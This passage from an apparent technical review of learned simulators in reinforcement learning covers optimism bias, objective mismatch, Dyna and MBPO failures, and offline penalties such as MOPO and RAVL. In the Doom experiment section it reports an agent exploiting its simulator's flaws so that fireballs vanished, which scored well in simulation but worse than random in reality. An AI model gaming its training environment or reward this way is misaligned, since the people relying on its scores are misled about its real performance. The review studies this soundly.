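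Four of the five agents had nevertheless played the real game well, with average scores of 17.7 to 20.8 out of 21. The fifth, DreamerV3, averaged −5.5, close to its published score of −4.0. When the agents' original policies played inside their own simulators, the rollouts looked consistent. The errors appeared when an outside policy took over, as expected from distribution shift, since each simulator had trained on recordings of its own agent's play. An agent that keeps adding real recordings mainly needs its simulator to be accurate in the situations its current policy reaches, so its score is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate elsewhere.

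The ball may vanish because leaving it out adds little to the training error. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 4,096-pixel image, a prediction without it still gets 99.9% of the pixels right. When Lu and colleagues gave errors around the ball extra weight in training, the simulated game visibly improved for DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. It didn't clearly improve for Simulus or for STORM, whose main fault was ignoring actions.

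Robot simulators have similar trouble in a closed loop, even when their overall success rates look reasonable. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) ran the same policies in seven learned simulators and in a reference environment (either a hand-built simulator or a real humanoid robot). In one cloth-collecting task, the robot dropped the cloth in the reference environment but tried to pick up the basket in a learned simulator. Both attempts count as failures, but a developer would fix them differently. In RoboTwin, one of the hand-built environments, the learned simulators' rates of planning errors and handling errors differed from the reference rates by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average.

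Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy's success rate fall sharply. In 95.2% of comparisons in RoboTwin, the learned simulators understated the change in success rate. An agent practising in them would get too little evidence that a slightly different position calls for a different action.

### Why simulators predict success

Most robot recordings are demonstrations of a task done correctly, because developers filter out failures or never collect them. Suppose a gripper closes near a cup in 100 recordings and the cup rises in 98. A network that predicts a rising cup regardless of the grip is right 98% of the time, and it gains little by learning what went wrong in the other two. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting tendency to predict success for actions that should fail "optimism bias".

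*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that even if the recordings include some failures, a simulator trained on only one action in each starting situation can fit its data without learning what a different action would have done.

Training on more successes can worsen a simulator's bias toward success. Yang and colleagues tested 12 versions of simulators and video generators by altering successful actions so that they should fail, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing the object early. After further training on mostly successful recordings of a humanoid robot, the smaller version of DreamDojo improved its score for completing tasks under normal actions from 14 to 92, but its score for preserving failures fell from 48.7 to 23.1. A larger version scored 12.8 for preserving failures both before and after. Eleven of the 12 failure scores are multiples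 of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases for each version, so small differences between scores mean little.

Yang and colleagues assumed from basic physics that the altered actions would fail, which can be wrong. Xu and colleagues ran 1,680 mildly or severely altered action sequences in one set of simulated tasks, and 1,196 still succeeded.

The other 484 were confirmed failures, which the researchers used to test Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts an action's outcome and gives that outcome a value. After extra training on the standard recordings, the model gave 80% of the failures a value above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for predicting success. Its average value for successes was only 0.003 higher than for failures. Adding altered sequences with confirmed outcomes to the training data reduced the share of failures valued as successes to between 30% and 43% in four training runs.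 In two small tests on a physical arm, a similar measure based on predicted images fell from 90% to 33%.

A less optimistic simulator isn't always more accurate, because one that predicts failure every time is never optimistic. On a set of longer tasks, the retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated more than 99% of successes as failures. The kind of failure in the training data matters too. With equal amounts of data, training on failures made by altering demonstrations produced a gap of 0.124 between the average values assigned to successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for failures from a policy's own fresh attempts. The altered sequences may be more useful for training because they show different actions leading to different results from the same starting point.

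Several other studies report false successes. In a bin-emptying task in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), the robot failed to pick up a cup, but the learned simulator showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring out the contents. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both simulators it tested made tasks easier than they were in reality.

Simulators don't always overestimate success. *WorldGym* (2025) generally underestimated the success of an unmodified robot policy, and overestimated it only after the researchers added random noise to the policy's actions. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) presents a simulator called Prophet, which produced realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target, even after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. The paper shows selected examples of these failures but doesn't report how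 often Prophet got failures right. Both results suggest that optimism depends on how far an action departs from the recordings used for training. An agent learning by trial and error often takes unusual actions, so it may encounter more false successes than a finished policy would.

### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a simulator to predict the next state accurately, then use it to find actions that earn reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls the difference between these two goals objective mismatch. The goals can conflict because some errors affect an agent's decisions far more than others, as in the work on value equivalence.

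Lambert and colleagues measured a simulator's accuracy by the probability it gave to the next states that actually occurred. They tested 1,000 simulators of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 of a running figure called half-cheetah, using a planner to search each one for a good sequence of actions rather than training a policy. When they measured accuracy on recordings of expert behaviour, the planner tended to earn more reward with more accurate simulators. Accuracy had no clear relationship with reward when they measured it on data from the full range of states.

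As a simulator trained on the pole-balancing task, reward peaked and then declined while accuracy on held-out data was still improving. A developer who stopped training when accuracy was highest would have kept a simulator that was worse for the task than one saved earlier.

In another experiment, the researchers looked for a simulator that was accurate but bad for planning. They took one with which planning earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98 even though accuracy rose slightly. The planned actions stayed much the same except at one moment, when a small change in the prediction led to a different choice. Ordinary training doesn't search for such simulators, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are.

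A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. One remedy is to give more weight to errors that matter for the task, as Lu and colleagues did with the ball. Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to states near the best course of action, which helped when data were scarce but required knowing that course in advance.

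### Comparing what the agent would do

A simulator of an online shop illustrates objective mismatch in text. In WebShop, a language-model agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of flawed prediction of a shop page. One leaves out irrelevant products, and the other the product the agent needs. The first scored 0.80 on a standard measure of word overlap and the second scored 0.96, although only the first lets the agent buy the right product.

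Their alternative, behaviour consistency, compares how an agent would respond to the real and predicted pages. A fixed language model reads each page and estimates the probability of the action that came next in the recordings. The score is

−|ℓ(predicted) − ℓ(real)|,

where ℓ is the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the word fragments that make up the action. A perfect score is zero. If the average corresponds to a probability of 0.8 per fragment on the real page and 0.1 on the predicted page, the score is −ln 8, or about −2.1. Because the difference is absolute, a page that makes the right action too obvious also loses points. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the score was 0.76 for the pages without irrelevant products and 0.10 for those without the needed one.

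Huang and colleagues then used the score as a reward to retrain the simulator. To test it, they let an agent complete tasks in the simulator and replayed its actions in the real environment. Retraining barely changed how often the WebShop simulator predicted the next page word for word (79.05% before, 79.19% after). But the replayed actions solved 14 of the 29 tasks that an agent based on the language model Qwen3-8B could solve in the real shop, up from 10 before retraining. For GPT-5, a stronger model, the corresponding share rose only from 73% to 74%. The researchers trained each version of the simulator once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

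In TextWorld, a text adventure game, the simulator was too easy. An agent based on Qwen3-32B solved every task in the original simulator, but replaying the same actions in the real game solved only 49% of the tasks. The agent solved 97% when it played the real game directly. Retraining the simulator raised its word-for-word accuracy from 65% to 73%, but the replayed actions still solved only 52% of the tasks.

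Retraining did make the simulator better at exposing weak agents. An agent based on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had 85 false successes in 200 tasks with the original simulator and 19 with the retrained one.

### Whether test scores predict useful training

Few studies compare a simulator's scores with the quality of policies trained in it. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) observes that earlier benchmarks rarely tested whether simulators could support continuous policy training and adds such a test. The original *WorldArena* (2026) did train policies on generated data and found that the best-looking video generators gained little on robot-specific measures.

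*GigaWorld-1* (2026) gives more support to visual scores. Across the simulators it compared, visual fidelity correlated at 0.78 with how consistently policies behaved in closed-loop tests, compared with 0.71 for geometry and 0.59 for the meaning of the scene. However, it studies simulators used to evaluate finished policies, which can't learn to exploit errors as a policy in training can. Yang and colleagues also found that visual fidelity is a poor guide to whether a simulator follows the actions it receives.

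A model can become better at predicting failure while performing worse at the task. When Xu and colleagues trained a version of Cosmos Policy on altered grasps in simulated kitchens, it became somewhat better at telling successes from failures, but it opened a drawer in only 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28. Cosmos Policy uses the same network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so it may have partly learned to imitate the failed grasps. After longer training, it opened the drawer in 26 of 30 attempts.

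*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) provides a more direct test by training policies entirely inside a simulator of a block-pushing task. The simulator sometimes predicted that noisy actions would succeed when they actually failed. Adding 8,000 failed attempts to its training data reduced this error, and the policies' average success rate rose from 17.3% to 18.5%. Results varied by about two percentage points between runs, so the higher success rate may be due to chance.

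## Experiments that mix real and simulated experience

Adding simulated experience to real experience has sped up learning on some tasks and stopped it on others, sometimes with the same algorithm and settings. These experiments give the most direct evidence of whether learned simulators slow learning, because researchers can often train the same agent without the simulator for comparison. The "real" environment is usually a program, such as an Atari game or a physics engine, so researchers can also test the agent with an exact simulator.

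### Early gains and a fairer baseline

In a maze experiment reported in the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Dyna needed 62,000 real steps to find the best policy, while Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from real experience only, needed 531,000. Dyna made about six times as many updates as Q-learning. However, each action in the maze always had the same result. Aminmansour and colleagues point out that an agent in a small environment of this kind can learn a perfect model by recording in a table what followed each action. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about flawed simulators.

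Part of such a gain may also come from training more often, which an agent could do without a simulator by reusing its recordings. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, separated the two effects in six Atari games. One version of DQN trained on 100,000 real frames plus 100 simulated frames for every real one. An exact copy of the game generated each simulated frame by taking a single step from a recently visited state. Another version had no simulator but trained a hundred times as often as usual on its real frames. In five of the six games, the version with the exact copy did little better, probably because a single step from a familiar state produces much the same data as the recordings already contain.

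Experience replay is the reuse of recorded experience. *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) examined when a learned model is worth using. According to Aminmansour and colleagues, the paper showed that updating value estimates with an inaccurate model can make an agent perform poorly, and it recommended simulating forwards only to choose the next action. It also identified an advantage of models over replay, the ability to work backwards from an important state to the states that might lead to it.

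### How long to make the rollouts

Holland and colleagues also varied the length of the rollouts but kept the number of simulated frames the same. For each real step, the agent might run 100 rollouts of one step, 10 rollouts of ten steps or a single rollout of 100 steps. When the simulator was an exact copy of the game, one-step rollouts scored worst in every game. Longer rollouts clearly beat extra training on the recordings and approached the scores of an agent trained on 10 million real frames. In longer rollouts, the current policy reaches situations that the recordings don't contain, so the agent can get new and accurate experience from an exact simulator.

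A learned simulator is also more likely to be wrong in those situations. When the researchers used a simulator trained in advance on recordings of skilled play, medium-length rollouts worked best in most games. In Asterix, ten-step rollouts led to higher scores than shorter or longer ones. Space Invaders was an exception because the simulator had trouble predicting bullets, which are as small as the ball in Pong.

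The agents generally scored lower when the simulator learned alongside them instead of starting from recordings of skilled play. In three of the six games, they still consistently outscored agents given extra training. The gain was modest, but Holland and colleagues believed it was the first time a learned simulator had reduced the amount of real experience needed in Atari games.

Janner and colleagues' bound for short rollouts describes a similar tradeoff between novelty and error, but in their 2019 experiments with MBPO, a single simulated step was enough to produce a strong agent. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found the same on six tasks in OpenAI Gym, a benchmark suite that includes simulated walking and hopping robots. One-step MBPO learned as efficiently as the original version with longer rollouts, and faster than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the same agent trained without simulated data.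 In Atari, however, one-step rollouts added little.

### Hallucinated values

One-step rollouts avoid compounding error, but a single wrong prediction can still mislead an agent if the predicted state is one the agent can't reach. Aminmansour and colleagues propose the hallucinated value hypothesis, which holds that updating the values of real states toward those of simulated states hinders learning.

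They tested it in BorderWorld, a 42-by-42 grid in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the centre and nothing elsewhere. The agent can never enter the border around the edge. The simulator was perfect except for one deliberate flaw: it predicted that the agent could step into the border. They also set all values to 1 at the start, so that places the agent had never visited looked attractive.

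Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the agent is next to the western border, 20 moves from the goal. The error spreads in four steps.

1. The simulator predicts that moving west takes the agent into a border cell.
2. The agent looks up the value of that cell. It has never been there, so the value is still 1.
3. The agent updates its estimate for moving west towards 0.95 × 1, or 0.95. Heading for the goal is worth only 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38.
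4. The agent therefore tries to move west. It can't enter the border cell and discover that the cell is worthless, so real experience never corrects the cell's value. Further simulated steps keep raising the estimate for moving west.

States that the agent can reach but rarely visits can cause the same problem, because their values rest on very little experience.

Aminmansour and colleagues compared four variants of Dyna, which differ in the direction the simulator runs and the type of update. The simulator runs either forwards from a known state or backwards to states that might have preceded it. A one-step update moves a state's value towards the value of the next state in the rollout. A multi-step update adds up the rewards along the rollout and uses the value of its final state.

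A rollout that runs backwards from a real state has that state as its last in time, so the backward multi-step variant always updates towards a real state's value. The other three variants can update a real state's value towards that of a simulated state. For comparison, the experiments also included a version of the backward one-step variant that stops after one simulated step, which likewise uses only the values of real states.

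They then tested all five on three standard benchmarks: Catcher, a game of catching falling objects; Puddleworld, a navigation task; and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The simulators for these were neural networks trained on 100,000 recorded steps, with no deliberate flaws. The table shows the results with fixed simulators. "Better" and "worse" are relative to Q-learning, the same agent without simulated updates.

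| Dyna variant | BorderWorld | Catcher | Puddleworld | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Stalled | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Forward, multi-step | Stalled | Worse | Worse | Not better |
| Backward, one-step | Stalled | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Backward, multi-step | Succeeded | Better | Better | Better |
| Backward, single simulated step | Succeeded | Better | Worse | Better |

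In BorderWorld, the three variants that stalled had falsely high values for real cells near the border. This is good evidence that the mechanism can occur, but the researchers designed both the simulator's flaw and the starting values to produce it. The three benchmarks are more informative about ordinary simulators. In two of them, the same variants learned less well than they would have without a simulator.

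Hallucinated values may not explain all of that difference. The single-step version avoids them but still did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread information about rewards too slowly. The backward multi-step variant spreads that information quickly, which could account for part of its lead. Backward simulation is difficult, though, because several states can lead to the same one and the policy affects which of them is most likely.

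Retraining the simulator every 32 real steps generally helped the forward variants, but the backward multi-step variant still outperformed them in Catcher and Puddleworld. New real experience can eventually correct a state value that is too high, but if the value is too low, the agent avoids that state and never collects the experience that would correct the simulator.

### The same algorithm in two benchmark suites

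MBPO did well in OpenAI Gym but poorly in the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar tasks and the same physics engine. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used identical settings in both. In six of 15 DeepMind Control tasks, MBPO never improved on its random starting policy, while SAC began improving at once. On the rest, it ranged from learning more slowly than SAC to matching it. (The paper's conclusion says that simulated data made learning less efficient in all 15 tasks, which doesn't fit the cases where MBPO matched SAC.)

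Another algorithm, Aligned Latent Models, had the same problem, although it uses a different base agent from MBPO and predicts compressed states. It made no progress on the same six tasks with simulated rollouts, but did well without them.

Tuning did not solve the problem either. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings on two tasks, getting a one-legged hopper to stand up and getting a humanoid to do the same. None worked consistently, even though some reduced the simulator's error. On the hopper task, one run briefly reached a return of 93 before collapsing, whereas SAC averaged 300 after 50,000 steps.

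Simulator error was one possible cause of MBPO's failures. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil divided the size of each prediction error by the size of the correct answer. This relative error settled well below 25% in the six Gym tasks, but above 25% in the six DeepMind Control tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% in the hopper tasks among them. A simulator that always predicted zero would score exactly 100%. They measured the errors over single steps in the agent's own recordings, so neither compounding error nor unfamiliar states can explain them.

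With exact physics in place of the learned simulator, MBPO improved on tasks where it had failed completely, so simulator error explains much of the harm. But it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC in four of the six tasks tested. One possible reason is that the test still used one-step rollouts from stored states, which also added little in Atari when the simulator was exact.

The learned simulator also disrupted the critic, which in most of the failed tasks predicted far too little return or none at all. The underestimates were much smaller when exact physics replaced the learned simulator. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect that simulated transitions contradict the real ones, so the critic's targets keep changing. A standard method for limiting the critic's output reduced the problem but did not make MBPO consistently better than SAC.

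Another part of the problem was that MBPO updates its networks 20 times for every real step, and such heavy training can leave a network less able to learn. When the researchers periodically reset the policy and critic, MBPO made progress on three of the six failed tasks and overtook ordinary SAC on two of them. But SAC with the same resets did even better on most tasks.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) suggests that the gap between the two suites is not fundamental, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had concluded it was. It attributes MBPO's failure partly to unreliable predictions about actions the agent didn't take, which can occur even when the one-step error looks low. With two changes, MBPO beat SAC on every DeepMind Control task tested except hopper-hop and hopper-stand, usually by a large margin. The original failure was therefore largely due to MBPO's design rather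 than to mixing real and simulated data. Both exceptions use the hopper, for which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had measured the largest simulator errors.

### How bad predictions can misdirect exploration

A flawed simulator can also affect which real experience the agent collects. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a feedback loop in which the simulator makes false predictions outside the area its recordings cover, and the policy trained on those predictions explores the wrong places. The new recordings are then less useful, so the simulator stays inaccurate and the policy keeps learning from its errors.

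Their method adds five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the next observation in compressed form. If the five disagree, the simulator is probably in unfamiliar territory. The agent uses this disagreement in two ways:

- It earns a bonus for going where the networks disagree, so that it collects recordings the simulator needs.
- It discards a simulated rollout if at least a quarter of its steps have unusually high disagreement. "Unusually high" means more than two standard deviations above the average for that point in a rollout, because disagreement normally grows as a rollout continues.

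After 100,000 training steps on a highway in CARLA, a hand-built driving simulator, the modified agent earned an average reward of 476 and drove 502 metres, compared with 375 and 391 metres for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. If that measure adds up over the whole drive, the two agents had about the same crash intensity per metre, so the modified agent drove further without clearly becoming safer.

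The modified agent also beat DreamerV3 on all six DeepMind Control tasks in the study, with an average score of 608 to 457, and in all five Atari games. These comparisons probably overstate the usual gain, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which DreamerV3 was weak.

The results are consistent with the feedback loop but don't establish it. In CARLA, the exploration bonus and the rollout filter each improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, and the full agent visited a wider range of states. But a bonus for exploring new places can help an agent even if simulator errors hadn't been misdirecting it. Establishing the loop would require measuring whether an inaccurate simulator leads to worse recordings, and whether those recordings make the next simulator less accurate.

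### The Dreamer family

Dreamer agents show that simulator errors need not prevent efficient learning. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil say that DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, needs less real experience than other leading agents in the DeepMind Control Suite, so they don't claim that every Dyna-style method fails there.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) compared the original Dreamer with a version of SAC adapted to learn from images. Dreamer scored higher on all four DeepMind Control tasks they tested. It scored 751 to SAC's 495 on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs, and 182 to 86 on hopper-hop, which MBPO can't reliably solve. The scores come from only three training runs per agent, and some varied widely.

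Liu and colleagues also report results for agents without a simulator. In CARLA, the best of these earned a reward of 208, well below DreamerV3's 375. On the six DeepMind Control tasks, however, two of these agents had higher average scores than DreamerV3. The largest gap was in Finger Spin, where a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning. DreamerV3 scored 401 on this task, and the best agent without a simulator scored 847. Liu and colleagues suggest that such fast, precise motion is hard to simulate.

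None of these comparisons isolates the simulator's effect as clearly as the comparison of MBPO with SAC. Dreamer's policy learns only from simulated rollouts, so it couldn't learn without the simulator. The agents it is compared with also differ from it in their networks and training methods. The results show that an agent can learn efficiently from an imperfect simulator, but not how much the simulator's errors harm the agent's performance.

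One way to check whether simulator errors harm an agent is to compare its predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* combines a learned policy with planning. At every real step, the agent uses the simulator to generate five possible action sequences from its policy and adjusts each one to raise the predicted return. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

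On Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright, predicted and actual returns differed little, which suggests that the agent wasn't exploiting the simulator much. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to short rollouts and frequent replanning, which lets the agent correct its mistakes. But they checked only this task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run. The agent also averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so its policy was far from optimal even though its predicted returns were close to the actual ones.

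Adding the planner to Dreamer raised its average score on all four tasks, with an increase from 182 to 298 on hopper-hop. This fits van Hasselt and colleagues' view that forward simulation helps an agent choose its next action. It doesn't support using simulation only for this, because the policy that proposed the actions had also learned from simulated rollouts.

### What separates help from harm

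Simulated experience helps when it is accurate enough to learn from and adds information missing from the agent's recordings. Shorter rollouts are more accurate but add less that is new. Shortening rollouts is not enough when the simulator is badly wrong about the very next step, as it was in MBPO's failures. Longer rollouts are riskier when they exceed the length used to train the simulator. Spieler and Behnke found that planning further ahead lowered the return in some environments, possibly for this reason.

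Fresh real-world data helps if it covers situations that the simulator gets wrong. Continuing to act doesn't ensure this, because the policy may avoid places whose value the simulator underestimates, or keep returning to places that the simulator already predicts well. A reward bonus for visiting states where several learned models disagree encourages the agent to explore other places, though it also sends the agent into situations it doesn't understand.

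Uncertainty estimates can indicate which simulated experience to distrust. Spieler and Behnke tested this with five networks that each estimated future return on a task in which a simulated dog has to run. Episodes in which the networks disagreed more tended to earn much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on how the agent chose its actions. (A correlation of −1 would mean that episodes with more disagreement always earned less.) Disagreement was less strongly correlated with the size of the error in the estimates, at 0.46 to 0.68, and networks trained on the same recordings can agree on a wrong answer.

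Acting on these estimates has had mixed results. The rollout filter helped DreamerV3 in CARLA. Spieler and Behnke added a penalty for uncertain plans to TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a learned simulator, and performance fell in all three groups of tasks they tested. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* also tested two relatives of MBPO that use uncertainty to filter, penalise or reject simulated data. Both failed in the same way as MBPO until the researchers applied the changes that had fixed MBPO.

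## Experiments that train wholly inside a fixed simulator

When an agent trains wholly inside a fixed simulator, no new recordings are added to correct the simulator's errors, which can make the agent's final policy worse however long it trains. Some agents trained this way have scored almost perfectly in the simulator but worse than random play in the real environment. Others have outperformed every recording they learned from. Much of the difference comes from how the training method handles situations that the recordings don't cover.

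### The Doom agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber gave the first clear demonstration of the problem in their Doom experiment. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750. The simulator predicted both the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. The policy had a single layer of weights, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusted by trying many variants in the simulator and favouring those that survived longest.

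The agent learned to move so that fireballs disappeared, and in some simulated games its movements kept the monsters from firing at all. In the real game, the monsters fired despite these movements. Ha and Schmidhuber think the trick was easier to find because the policy received the simulator's internal memory as well as the current frame. Training could therefore favour movements that pushed the memory into a state from which no fireballs followed.

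The researchers trained agents at five settings of the temperature parameter, which controls the simulator's randomness, and tested each agent in the real game.

| Temperature | Simulated score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 1.00, the simulator samples the next frame from the network's predicted distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes. At 0.10 the monsters do not shoot, so almost any policy survives to the end and training does not favour policies that dodge. The agent trained at this setting did slightly worse in the real game than random play.

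Added randomness prevented the exploit by making it unreliable. Suppose a game contains 50 fireballs, and an agent that relies on the exploit dies as soon as one gets through. If the exploit stops 99% of fireballs, the agent survives the whole game 61% of the time. If randomness cuts that to 90%, the agent survives only 0.5% of the time, and learning to dodge yields much more reward.

Too much randomness lowers the real score, both because the policy adapts to fireballs that swerve more than real ones and because unavoidable deaths shrink the difference in score between a good dodge and a poor one. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. It also covers only five temperatures, so the best one could lie anywhere between 1.00 and 1.30.

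The worst results came from settings that distorted the learned distribution. At a temperature of 1.00, which adds no distortion, the simulator overstated the agent's score but still trained an agent that beat the task's previous best leaderboard score of 820. The simulated score fell with every increase in temperature, so a developer who could see only simulated scores would have chosen 0.10. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was better.

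### Penalising uncertain predictions

Training inside a fixed simulator is a form of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings with no further practice in the real environment. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, introduced the practice of making the simulator pessimistic wherever its predictions are uncertain, and many later methods do the same.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

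penalised reward = r − λu.

Here r is the predicted reward, u estimates the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, instead ends the rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues favor the penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar situations.

The gap between a policy's simulated and real return is a discounted sum over the simulated steps. Each step contributes the difference in real value between the next states that the simulator predicts and those that would actually follow. If the penalty λu is at least as large as that difference at every step, the penalised return that the agent maximises can't exceed the real return.

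In the example of the car at the pedestrian crossing, holding speed had an expected return of 5.9 in the simulator, where the pedestrian stepped out 1% of the time, and −0.7 in reality, where she stepped out 10% of the time. Waiting earned 3.6. Suppose the simulator is exact except for the probability that she steps out.

1. The error u is 0.09 at the step where the car enters the crossing, and zero elsewhere.
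2. Hitting the pedestrian instead of clearing the crossing changes the reward from 10 to −100, so λ is 110 and the penalty is 110 × 0.09 = 9.9.
3. Discounting over eight steps reduces the penalty to 9.9 × 0.95⁸, or about 6.6.
4. The penalised return from holding speed is 5.9 − 6.6 = −0.7. Waiting still earns 3.6, so the agent waits.

The penalised return equals the real one here because the simulator's error does as much harm as an error of that size can. In most cases the penalty would be too severe, but it can also be too small if the estimate of u is too low. The agent switches to waiting only if u exceeds about 0.032. If every network had learned from the same careful drivers and the estimate were 0.02, holding speed would still earn 4.4 after the penalty, and the agent would choose it over waiting.

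Yu and colleagues also prove that the final policy's real return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the total discounted error the simulator makes along the other policy's rollouts. The factor of 2 is there because the simulator may underestimate the other policy's return and the penalty lowers it further. If the simulator is accurate about the behaviour in the recordings, the trained policy should therefore do at least about as well as that behaviour.

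The guarantee holds only if u is a true upper bound on the error, which nobody can calculate without knowing the real environment. MOPO instead estimates u by training several networks, each of which predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward, and taking the largest standard deviation among them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to choose.

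*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement among the networks, which reflects a shortage of data. MOPO's original estimate also rises when the environment itself is unpredictable. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO study tried only that estimate, and later researchers tested others.

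Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated walking, running and hopping bodies. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The scores are averages over 12 datasets, which range from random movement to a mixture that includes expert behaviour.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| SAC, without a simulator | 4 |
| MBPO, with a simulator but no penalty | 24 |
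| Imitation of the recordings | 25 |
| BRAC-v, an offline method without a simulator | 30 |
| MOPO | 37 |

Even without a penalty, agents trained in the fixed simulator did much better than agents trained with SAC on the recordings alone, but on average no better than imitation. MOPO beat unpenalised MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. The exception was a hopper dataset that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO 56 and imitation 112. Scores varied widely between training runs, so the averages are rough.

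A pessimistic agent could still learn behaviour that wasn't in the recordings. In another test, the recordings showed a half-cheetah running, and the agent had to learn to jump while running. MOPO earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for unpenalised MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded episode. When a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead, MOPO earned 2,531 and MBPO earned 14. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since adapted MOPO's penalty for real robots.

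### Failure with a perfect simulator

Offline methods usually keep simulated rollouts short to limit compounding error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that short rollouts cause much of the failure that other researchers had blamed on simulator error. They call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier.

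Suppose the recordings cover cells 1 to 10 of a corridor, and each rollout lasts five steps. Cell 15 is then edge-of-reach, because the agent can reach it only by starting in cell 10 and moving right at every step.

1. The last transition of such a rollout leads from cell 14 to cell 15, so the agent updates the value of cell 14 towards the value of cell 15.
2. The rollout ends there. The agent never acts from cell 15, so its value remains whatever the network happens to output.
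3. If that value is too high, the estimates for cells 14, 13 and 12 rise in turn.
4. The policy starts heading for cell 15 and produces more rollouts that end there. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the earlier ones can raise cell 15's as well, and the estimates can climb without limit.

This resembles the hallucinated values in BorderWorld, except that cell 15 is a real place that the simulator may predict perfectly.

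To test their explanation, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned simulator with the benchmark's own physics and changed nothing else. If simulator error were the only problem, scores should have risen. The table gives average scores over nine D4RL datasets for MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, and for their own method, RAVL.

| Method | Learned simulator | True physics |
|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 97 | 39 |
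| RAVL | 94 | 96 |

MOBILE's score fell by more than 80% on five datasets but barely changed on two half-cheetah datasets, so the paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too strong. Penalties based on the simulator's uncertainty vanish when the simulator is exact. Sims and colleagues conclude that these penalties had helped partly by accident. Uncertainty is highest far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be, so the penalties had discouraged the agent from entering those states.

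Two further results support this account. When the researchers trained an agent in a learned simulator without any penalty, its value estimates grew exponentially. Explaining those estimates would have required simulated rewards of about 100 million, but the simulated rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true rewards. The agent was therefore not exploiting overestimated rewards.

The other result comes from a simple task in which a point moves around a plane. When a policy was trained with exact physics but rollouts of 10 steps instead of 30, its performance improved at first and then collapsed as it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Correcting only the values of edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

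RAVL uses several critics and updates each value towards the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The critics disagree most about states whose values they have never trained, so those states get low estimates. Once this had corrected the overestimation, replacing the learned simulator with exact physics raised the average score by only about two points. That difference is close to a direct measurement of how much simulator error lowered the score on this benchmark.

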